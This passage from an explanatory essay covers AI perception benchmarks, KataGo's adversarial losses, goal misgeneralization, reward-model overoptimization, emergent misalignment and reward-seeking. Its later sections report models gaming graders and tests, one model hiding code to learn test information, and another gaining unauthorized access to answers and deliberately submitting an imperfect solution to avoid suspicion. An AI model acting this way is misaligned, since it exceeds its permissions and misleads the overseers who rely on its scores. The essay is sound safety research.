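| Zhang and colleagues' 17 tasks, with code | Claude Fable 5 | 50.6% | 96.1% |

The best models can now count a few dozen separate shapes and find the connected pieces of a small, clean picture, but they still have trouble with crowded photographs, large diagrams and long curves. In Zhang and colleagues' test, no model counted the tangled loops correctly in any of the five pictures, with or without code, while all three human participants got all five right. The human scores also show that the image generator had not changed the number of loops.

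Zhang and colleagues tested models from before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so newer ones may do better. Nobody seems to have published scores for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 generations on the three earlier tests, so it is unclear whether those models still miscount a chicken's legs. One published example suggests that tracing remains a weak point. In Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), models see a painting of a traveler on a track and must say from which side of the picture the traveler entered. The track leads back to the bottom edge, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered "the lower-left side" on all three attempts. This is weak evidence because it is one example from a set chosen to illustrate failures, and their answer was close to correct.

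High averages can also hide unreliable performance, much as KataGo's rating did. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues grouped questions into families of four closely related ones and checked whether models were consistently right within each family. GPT-6.2 Astra at its low setting answered 94.9 percent of single questions correctly but was consistently right on only 74.3 percent of families. At a much higher setting, it was consistently right on 92.4 percent of families. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception.

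### Chain of thought, code and better images

A general-purpose model can make up for a missing internal rule in three ways. It can write out intermediate steps, which lets it do more sequential computation than one pass through its layers allows. It can write and run a program. It can also get a better view of the picture, for example by enlarging or rotating part of it.

*Seeing vs. Counting* tested connectivity, counting and cycles with questions that have very large answers. Each picture shows a grid of points with links between some neighbors, and the model has to count arrangements of these links. One question asks how many ways there are to keep just enough links to join all the points without forming a loop. For one drawing of 4 by 5 points, the answer is 324,268. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 60 such questions about grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points under different conditions.

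| What the model could use | Correct answers out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The picture and chain of thought | 0 |
| The picture and one program | 6 |
| Two views of the picture, close-ups, then a program | 49 |
| An exact list of the links, then a program | 57 |

Counting was nearly solved when the list of links was exact, so most of the failures with one program came from misreading the picture. The model therefore listed the links twice, once from the upright picture and once from a rotated copy. Where the lists disagreed, it looked at a close-up of the two points. This method reduces a global problem to many local judgments about whether two neighboring points share a link, and leaves the rest to the program. It produced a perfect list for 86 of 96 new grids. When the model read the upright picture twice instead, the number was 57, because it tended to miss the same links both times.

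Chain of thought helps on smaller grids, and the model needs more of it when the answer is larger. At its lowest setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 5,700 tokens per question, and its accuracy fell to half when the answer was around 1,600. At its highest setting, it used about 27,400 tokens, and its accuracy fell to half when the answer was about 1.3 million. The theoretical difficulty of a question mattered much less than the size of its answer. Counting the routes between opposite corners of a grid is harder in theory than counting the ways to join all its points, but the grid with 324,268 ways to join its points has only 200 routes. At the lowest setting, the model did about equally well on both kinds of question.

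More reasoning helps little when a model misreads the picture. Zhang and colleagues increased GPT-5.5's reasoning until each question cost nearly a hundred times as much, but its accuracy rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. On three tasks where the model lists what it passes along a path, most attempts went wrong within the first step or two. If the models had only run out of sequential steps, the beginning of each list should have been right.

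Code helped more, and it worked best for comparing shapes, where a program can cut out one shape and measure it against the others. It helped less on the five tasks that involve following a path, where Claude Fable 5 solved 10 of 25 pictures with code and GPT-5.5 solved one. A model also has to decide to use its tools and check the results. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for analyzing pictures, but it used them on only 30 percent of questions, usually answering at once with the familiar number. Using tools more often doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60 and 59 percent, although the Claude model used its tools 3.6 times as often.

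### What a count found with code shows

One picture in Zhang and colleagues' test shows beads joined by strands, and the question is how many regions the strands enclose. GPT-5.5 wrote a program to find the beads and strands, then applied Euler's formula. For a connected drawing, the formula gives the number of enclosed regions as strands minus beads plus one. The picture has 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer is 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. But the program confused some beads and strands with the cobblestones in the background and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, so the model answered 12.

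If the program had found every strand and bead, the model would have answered 10 without its network having to count anything in the picture. The network would have needed only to recall the formula, write a working program and subtract two numbers that the program printed. A network with no estimate of the number of regions would therefore be as likely to produce the correct answer as one that represents the number after a single pass. The wrong answer is more informative, because a reliable count formed by the network could have been used to reject 12 as too high.

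The same applies to connected components. When a language model writes a program to count them, the program keeps a record of visited pixels in the computer's memory, which Wu suspects KataGo's network has no equivalent of. With the program, the model can count components reliably, which is what matters to most users, but this doesn't show whether its network could do so alone.

Asking a model to answer immediately does not isolate a single pass either. When *Give the Model a Finger* told models to reply with only a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash still generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens, and 3,146 when there were 150 objects. Turning off hidden reasoning reduced the number of objects that GPT-5 mini could count reliably from seven to two. To find out what one pass computes, researchers would have to turn off both reasoning and tools, or examine the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues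 did for the length of a line of text.

### Misread pictures, tokens and leaked questions

A wrong answer does not establish that a model lacks a concept, because the error may come from an earlier stage. *Seeing vs. Counting* separates the stages by asking the model to copy out the picture's structure before it answers. On the smaller drawings, Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors, and in 115 of them it had copied the structure perfectly but then miscalculated. On large grids, misreading became the main problem. The model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal links but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When the researchers rotated the picture by 90 degrees, it again missed mostly the links that were now horizontal. Failing to understand what a link is would not explain why the errors depend on direction.

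Sometimes the encoder captures the necessary information, but the language model does not use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open-source models, and the probes detected overlapping circles and counted line crossings with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. Vo and colleagues trained a similar probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals in pictures. Their probe was right 95.3 percent of the time, but the complete model scored 49.7 percent and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

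Familiarity explains only part of this loss. When the pictures showed four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number, the probe reached 99.4 percent and the complete model only 65.5 percent. The model was very small, so this result may not apply to current ones. In larger models, Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, which suggests that recognizing the familiar object triggers the familiar answer.

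Language models can also misread text because of how it is split into tokens. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens that don't represent its letters individually. To count the r's, it must have learned how each token is spelled, so a wrong answer may come from not knowing the spelling rather than being unable to count. Putting spaces between the letters usually gives each letter its own token, and if the model then counts correctly, tokenization caused the earlier error.

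Correct answers can also mislead, because once a test is public, its questions and answers may enter the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues avoided standard eye charts partly for this reason. Generating new pictures for every test is safer, as *Seeing vs. Counting* did with its 96 grids. TopoPerception's patterns also allow this, because the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the grid. New pictures prevent a model from memorizing answers, but a developer could still train it on thousands of pictures from the same generator. The model might then learn a proxy rule that works only for that generator, as BERT did with logic puzzles.

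## The argument from missing concepts to unreliable goals

A miscounted chicken leg or a lost game of Go does little harm. These failures matter for AI safety because a similar gap might exist in what a system tries to do. The argument has five steps:

1. A system can perform extremely well while using a proxy rule for a concept that is central to its task.
2. Training corrects the proxy only if it includes enough cases where the proxy and the concept give different answers.
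3. A system's goals and values also depend on concepts that it has learned, such as harm or consent.
4. Strong optimization tends to find the cases where a proxy and the concept differ.
5. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence of good behavior in situations unlike training.

KataGo is good evidence for the first step, since few concepts are more central to Go than whether a group is safe. But one example proves only that this can happen, not that it is common.

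### Common concepts with rare exceptions

One objection to the second step is that harm and consent come up constantly in the text and feedback that language models learn from, whereas dangerous large loops are very rare in Go. KataGo's history supports this objection, because KataGo learned to judge most loops correctly once it trained on more of them.

Liberties and eyes come up in every game of Go, but KataGo still misjudged loops. Its training lacked positions where its rule gave the wrong answer. Similarly, a system might judge consent by whether the person said yes. This rule is right in nearly all everyday cases, but it fails when someone has threatened or misled the person, or when the person is too ill to understand the question. Training has to include enough of these exceptions, no matter how often consent comes up.

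Language models have an advantage here because people write a great deal about the exceptions. Courts and ethicists, for example, write far more about doubtful consent than about someone accepting a cup of tea. The second step is therefore weaker for hard cases that people have already discussed than for questions that arise only because AI systems can do something new, such as whether people freely agree to a request from a program that has practiced persuasion in millions of conversations.

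### A wrong belief or a wrong aim

KataGo loses to the adversary because it misjudges the position, not because its goal is no longer to win. With enough extra search, its predictions improve and it often finds the winning move. Better predictions would not have this effect on a program with a different goal.

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation and that its behavior fit some other goal. The test for capability is whether a little further training or a suitable prompt would bring the ability out. One agent had learned to follow an expert around a course. When given a bad guide, it followed skillfully and kept losing points, but when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Only following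 the bad guide counts as goal misgeneralization.

KataGo does not meet this definition, because no plausible alternative goal explains its losing moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a practical way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence. The researchers measure how well an agent achieves the suspected proxy goal, and how well it performs where the proxy and the intended goal require the same actions. High scores on both suggest that the agent learned the wrong goal, while low scores suggest incompetence.

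The difference matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores the predicted outcome. Improving the predictions makes the agent more competent, but if the scores are biased, it also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise warns that an agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

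KataGo's search looks for moves that the value output rates highly, so the value output resembles the model that scores outcomes. But the rules of Go determine who has won. A search that reaches the end of the game replaces the network's estimate with the actual result, so more search can correct the mistake. If a high estimate were itself the goal, there would be no result to check it against, and more search would only find better ways to raise the estimate.

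This makes the third step hard to test with Go. The programmers wrote the definition of winning into KataGo, but nobody can write a complete definition of harm. Suppose a system tries to avoid harm, but its learned concept of harm leaves out the loss of privacy. It could predict every consequence of an action correctly and still do the wrong thing. Because the concept defines the system's goal, better knowledge of the world would not necessarily fix the error.

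False beliefs can also lead to bad aims indirectly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set themselves intermediate targets. An agent that believes it can reach targets that it can't is less competent and more likely to choose a target it should have rejected. Reducing these false beliefs therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

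KataGo's mistakes show that a system can have a great deal of practice and a perfectly clear measure of success and still fail to learn a central concept correctly. This removes one reason to assume that a capable system must have the right concept of harm. But the mistakes are not evidence that such a system's concept of harm is wrong, or that a system which understands what people mean by harm will care about it.

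### Why accurate beliefs do not settle the goal

A capable system needs accurate beliefs, but it does not follow that capability will eventually produce the right goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They cite an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which acts optimally however its environment changes must have learned how cause and effect work there. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given.

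Friedl and colleagues then ask what training reveals about the goal. Let $U$ be the score that the developers use in training, $\tilde U$ another possible goal, and $\pi$ a way of choosing actions. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if, in every training condition $\sigma$,

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U]$$

So the best ways of acting are the same for both goals. If the goals call for very different actions elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ there.

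The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. This could favor the intended goal if it is simpler, but it could also favor a proxy, as Wu suspects happened with KataGo's count of liberties.

### The judge as a second point of failure

A gap can also enter through the system that rewards the agent, before the agent has formed any goal. People cannot rate every answer a language model gives in training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has learned a proxy for what people want, the language model may learn to satisfy the proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, because the developers supplied an imperfect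 goal, and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, where the model learns the wrong lesson from its training.

The research organization FAR.AI, whose staff worked on the KataGo attack, considers the judge the more worrying weakness. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that developers use to train or check it. A main system with good aims may be safe even if someone can occasionally fool it. But a flawed helper can give the main system bad aims.

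The judge's position is also closer to KataGo's. The Go adversary got a reward for every win, whatever flaw in KataGo made the win possible. Similarly, a language model gets a reward for every high score, whether the answer was good or the judge made a mistake. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the score.

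The essay estimates how likely a main system is to exploit different kinds of helper. These are the staff's own judgments, not measurements.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
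| The main system imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| An imitator of people becomes stronger by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| An auditing tool checks the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation carries less risk because a system trained only to match examples isn't rewarded for fooling anyone. An auditing tool is safer if its results aren't used in training. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed check. If they keep adjusting the training until the system passes, they may select one that fools the tool.

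The fourth step of the argument, that optimization finds the gaps, doesn't require an adversary. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 gets an excellent score only because the judge is wrong about it. An agent that compares ten plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. An agent that compares 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it if no good plan scores as high. An agent's choice therefore depends more on the judge's largest errors as it considers more plans.

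### Can fresh human feedback repair the judge?

KataGo did not change while the adversary trained against it, whereas developers can keep correcting a reward model. One commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that this makes the problem far less serious. When the main system produces a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, people see the answer, rate it badly and update the reward model. A weak reward model therefore requires more human feedback but does not leave the main system with bad goals. Developers can also penalize the main system for moving too far from its original behavior, which keeps it away from strange answers such as the gibberish that reward models sometimes score highly.

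One of the essay's authors accepted much of this but expected the system to need a very large amount of feedback. That amount might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the judge learns a general lesson from each correction, or exponentially if people have to correct most errors one at a time. The author's main concern was that training rewards unwanted behavior until a correction arrives, and that the correction might then either remove the behavior or teach the system to hide it better. The commenter thought that exploiting the reward model would usually just produce useless answers.

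The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go give the author some support, because new attackers kept winning. But the commenter's position only requires a judge that is right about the answers the main system currently gives, and people can check some of those. That is a much lower standard than withstanding every possible attack, which KataGo failed to do.

A model trained on a lot of text may also have already learned the relevant concept, so feedback only has to bring it out. The author suggested that this could explain why the method works well up to human level. To go far beyond that level, developers would need much longer training and would probably rely on the reward model for most of it, because human ratings are slow and expensive.

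Fresh ratings help only if people can recognize a bad answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system trained on an engineer's verdicts to predict whether computer code is correct. If every verdict in training is right, the system could have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer will say about it. The two rules give the same answers until the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

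They prove two results about such a judge. If the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that gets the highest possible reward under all conditions must predict the judge's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable systems may still produce one that predicts the verdict. Perfect feedback on easy cases therefore does not guarantee honest answers on hard ones. Like their result about goals, the second result does not establish how often real training would go wrong.

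### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The argument would be much weaker if capable learners tended to arrive at human concepts anyway, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, divides the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting things far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that many different kinds of learner will come to use roughly the same summaries.

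Wentworth's example is a box of bouncing balls. Tiny uncertainties about the balls grow with every collision, so their exact positions soon become unpredictable, but their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the box's effects has good reason to track these three quantities and little use for other details.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes an earlier certainty that Go programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly, because the game is simple and has few concepts. KataGo's losses therefore seemed to count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. They seem to conflict most sharply with Wentworth's further claim, in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that natural concepts have gaps between them, with no second natural concept arbitrarily close to the first. This would explain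 how people can learn what "snow" means from a few examples, since a rough indication is enough to pick out one concept. It would also help AI safety, because developers could indicate roughly what they mean and expect a system to settle on the right concept. KataGo seems to contradict this claim because it learned something close to the concept of liberties but not the concept itself.

If Wu's reply is right and KataGo learned a different natural concept, there may still be gaps between natural concepts. But those gaps would not help developers much, because a rough indication may not be enough to choose between two natural concepts that agree in nearly every case.

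Another reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took the attack as evidence for natural abstractions. People can describe the winning strategy in terms of living groups and capturing races, and can learn to use it. An adversary might instead have won through a long series of odd moves with no pattern that humans could find. This suggests that the adversary and human players share some concepts, or at least that the adversary's behavior fits human concepts well, but it does not explain why KataGo lacked one of them.

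A third reply was that natural abstractions exist but are hard to find, so more capable systems will find them. A critic answered that calling a concept natural makes little sense if it is no easier to find than a slightly wrong version of it. The evidence from Go cannot settle this disagreement, because it comes from one game and a few kinds of network, and the explanation that KataGo miscounts liberties is still a hypothesis. The losses are compatible with Wentworth's claim that learners will use approximately the same concepts, but they show why an approximate match may not be enough when an opponent is looking for the difference.

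### Are human values a natural concept?

Even if the hypothesis holds for trees and snow, it may not hold for values. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice also depends on human instincts, which evolved through a long and partly accidental history. A system could learn a lot about the physical world without learning the same concept of justice.

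In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was fairly optimistic about this, giving a 70 percent chance that many kinds of system trained to make predictions would represent human values in a simple form. In later comments, Wentworth considered the things people care about, such as trees and other people, more likely to be natural concepts than values themselves.

Representing human values is only one step toward pursuing them. Wentworth points out that any data about what people want are a proxy, because they record what people said or chose under particular conditions. If the data are too poor, training may rule out the right values. If they are very detailed, the system may learn to model how people produced them, much as a system might learn to predict an engineer's verdicts. The hope is that the data fall in between, so that the easiest way for the system to score well is to use the values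 it already represents. Wentworth gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance, assuming the system does represent human values, and gave the whole path, from representing those values to pursuing them, about 10 percent.

Language models have one clear advantage over KataGo because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts, and they need those concepts to predict it. KataGo learned from its own games, with no explanation of what a liberty is. Human examples alone may not be enough, since Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged loops. But a record of moves contains far less information about players' concepts than a written explanation does.

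### When people disagree about the right answer

The rules of Go settle what counts as a capture, but values have no rule book, and new situations can reveal that a familiar concept was never fully defined. One commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of land ownership. American law traditionally held that owning land included everything above it, without limit. When airplanes arrived, this meant any landowner could forbid them to fly overhead, so the law had to change. Before then, people could use the concept without deciding how high ownership extended.

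In such a case, it may be meaningless to ask whether a system's proxy differs from the true concept. The comparison with Go works best where nearly everyone agrees on the answer, for example that a threat invalidates consent. Where people disagree, developers also have to decide whose judgment the system should follow. The philosophers Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record gives little assurance that a system faithful to human preferences would be safe. They also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust those values.

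Disagreement also makes a flawed concept harder to detect. When KataGo misjudges a loop, it loses its stones, which makes the mistake obvious. If a system misjudges whether an action is fair, there may be no such clear sign, and reviewers may disagree about whether it made a mistake.

### Can a system reason its way past a blind spot?

Unlike KataGo, a general-purpose model can notice that a situation is unfamiliar, recall what people have written about similar cases and ask someone before acting. If it can explain why a frightened person's "yes" is not consent, it has a way to correct a quick judgment based only on the word.

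KataGo's search is a limited form of such reflection, and it helped without removing the flaw. Reasoning about values may be less reliable than that search because it has no final score to reach, and each step may depend on the same flawed concept. But it may also be more reliable in one way, because the model can draw on many people's arguments, while KataGo's search relies only on its own network. In both cases, reasoning helps only if the system acts on its conclusion. A system with the wrong aim could understand what people mean by consent and use that knowledge to get around it.

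People have blind spots too. FAR.AI's essay gives the example of cult members who gave up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, and suggests that people may have other, undiscovered weaknesses because experiments on humans are expensive. A fair standard therefore can't require a system never to fail. But the Go adversary needed a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Nobody can practice that way on a person, but anyone with a copy of an AI system can, and an attack they find will usually work on every other copy.

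### How much evidence is good behavior?

The fifth step depends on how often a proxy would have been caught. Suppose that a system's proxy for consent fails in one everyday case in 1,000, and that developers test the system on 100 such cases. It passes every one of them with probability

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$$

A system with the right concept would always pass, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that the system has it by only about 1.1. With 3,000 cases, a system using the proxy would pass about 5 percent of the time, and a perfect score would multiply the odds by about 20.

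A system that passes even the small test probably makes few mistakes in similar everyday cases, so the argument's conclusion is too broad if it refers to every situation outside training. The argument is strongest where someone, or the system's own optimization, selects the cases in which the proxy fails. A proxy that fails in one case in a million would pass the test of 3,000 everyday cases 99.7 percent of the time. Developers would be much more likely to catch it by searching for failures, as the adversary's training did with KataGo.

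## Experiments on how goals and values generalize

KataGo's losses provide little evidence about learned goals, because its programmers wrote the definition of winning into it. To study learned goals, researchers train a system in situations where two possible goals lead to the same actions, then test it in situations where the goals conflict.

### A coin at the end of every level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the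 end of the level.

An agent like this still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

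Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. For comparison, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 percent of its training games from looped positions, and later a few tenths of a percent.

The difference in shares probably isn't the main reason why KataGo remained exploitable. The same simple rule works wherever the coin is, whereas loops vary in their liberties, their eyes and the groups around them. Langosco and colleagues also placed the coins at random in their tests, while KataGo faced an adversary that searched for its remaining mistakes. KataGo also improved greatly in ordinary play. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a wrong goal is easier to correct than a wrong concept.

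A little variety in training does not always correct a goal. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them everywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a larger region around the corner, the mouse kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though it sometimes missed the reward as a result.

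In another of their mazes, the reward was a yellow line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, so choosing by color was reasonable, though its developers might not have wanted it.

A fourth task rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had come to pursue the keys themselves, which in training had been a means to the reward.

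### Does the agent have one wrong goal?

Like KataGo, the CoinRun agent has separate policy and value outputs. Langosco and colleagues compared the value output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The value output was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The policy and value outputs had learned different proxies. The policy followed the rule "move right", while the value output assigned high value to reaching the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although its value output was highest just before the wall. Looking for a single goal inside such a network can therefore be misleading.

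Langosco and colleagues define a wrong goal by behavior instead. Suppose that an agent takes a path $\tau$ through a test environment and gets little reward. They calculate how likely that path would be for an agent pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. They then make a similar calculation for policies that pursue no goal. If the path is more likely under the first calculation, the agent has pursued the wrong goal rather than simply failed.

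On a small grid, this method assigned a 99.99 percent probability of pursuing a goal to an agent that headed for the goal's old location. It assigned a probability of 6.7 percent to an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. However, the method needs a list of possible goals with sensible prior probabilities, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the environment grows.

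By this standard, the CoinRun agent has a different aim. It could also lack a concept, because an agent that always finds the coin by the wall doesn't need to distinguish the coin from the wall. Agents trained with a few moved coins did learn to go for them, so the network was able to represent the difference.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. A reward supplied by a reward model can itself be wrong, and Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

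Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its ratings to train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion weights. They then optimized a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models and tracked how the true reward changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to raise its score. Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the original one. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change in true reward closely followed these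 curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The measured score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 37 percent of the distance at which the gain returns to zero.

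Best-of-$n$ sampling moves slowly along its curve as $n$ grows. The divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and the distance is its square root, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 only doubles the distance, from about 1.2 to about 2.4.

Larger reward models, and those trained on more ratings, allowed a larger gain in true reward. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its original behavior had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty limited the damage but did not produce a better answer at any given distance from that behavior. The argument that such penalties keep a system away from strange answers might suggest a better result, although Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on their training settings.

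Here the judge lacked the concept, since it had learned only an approximation to the true reward. The falling curve does not show whether the language model had formed an aim of its own. The model could have learned to represent the judge and try to get high scores from it, or training could have strengthened whatever style of answer scored well.

Newer models can exploit a judge more directly, without having to discover each flaw by trial and error. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model that learns from documents what reward models prefer will start to behave accordingly.

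For coding tasks, the judge is often a program that runs tests, and models have learned to exploit these programs too. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by the research organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. To do this, a model must represent the people or programs that check its work, at least for that task.

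### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Training KataGo on one kind of loop did not protect it from other kinds. Language models, by contrast, seem to have learned something more general about good and bad conduct, which researchers discovered by accident.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example by recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

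In a control experiment, the assistant's code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. This version caused almost no misalignment. The effect therefore depended on whether the code betrayed the user's trust, which means the model had learned more than a habit of writing bad code.

Later work traced the change to features inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke down a model's activations before and after such training into recurring features. Strengthening one especially important feature, which they named "toxic persona", made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behavior.

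Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested how widely models share this mechanism in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took the direction in one misaligned model's activations that distinguished its bad answers from good ones. Removing that direction from other versions of the model, including some trained on different harmful data, greatly reduced their misalignment as well.

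These results are partly encouraging. If a model represents good and bad conduct broadly, developers do not have to teach it to avoid each kind of bad conduct separately, and correcting it in one area can improve its behavior in others.

But a broad representation also gives a small error in the training data a wide effect, even when the data look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which individually innocuous biographical facts produced broad misalignment.

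Rewarding a model for cheating can have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that training on obvious reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score) made models behave worse in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable partly prevents this. That fits the computer security class result, because in both cases the same action no longer counts as a betrayal.

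In emergent misalignment, the model needs some representation of bad conduct to extend bad conduct from insecure code to politics. Training changed how the model acted on that representation. This is closer to a change of aim than to a missing concept, although the new aim was unstable, since most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable.

The features also give little evidence about difficult cases. A feature that distinguishes a villain from a helpful assistant may not distinguish free consent from consent given under subtle pressure. A model could have a very general representation of bad conduct and still misjudge borderline cases.

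### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will usually behave the same in training. A grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

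The researchers wrote a description of a fictional world, and a language model expanded it into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers one code style and users prefer the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and compared the code the two copies wrote. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the trained model could not just imitate an example.

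If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader favors, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style when its grader favors the opposite, the result is the gap

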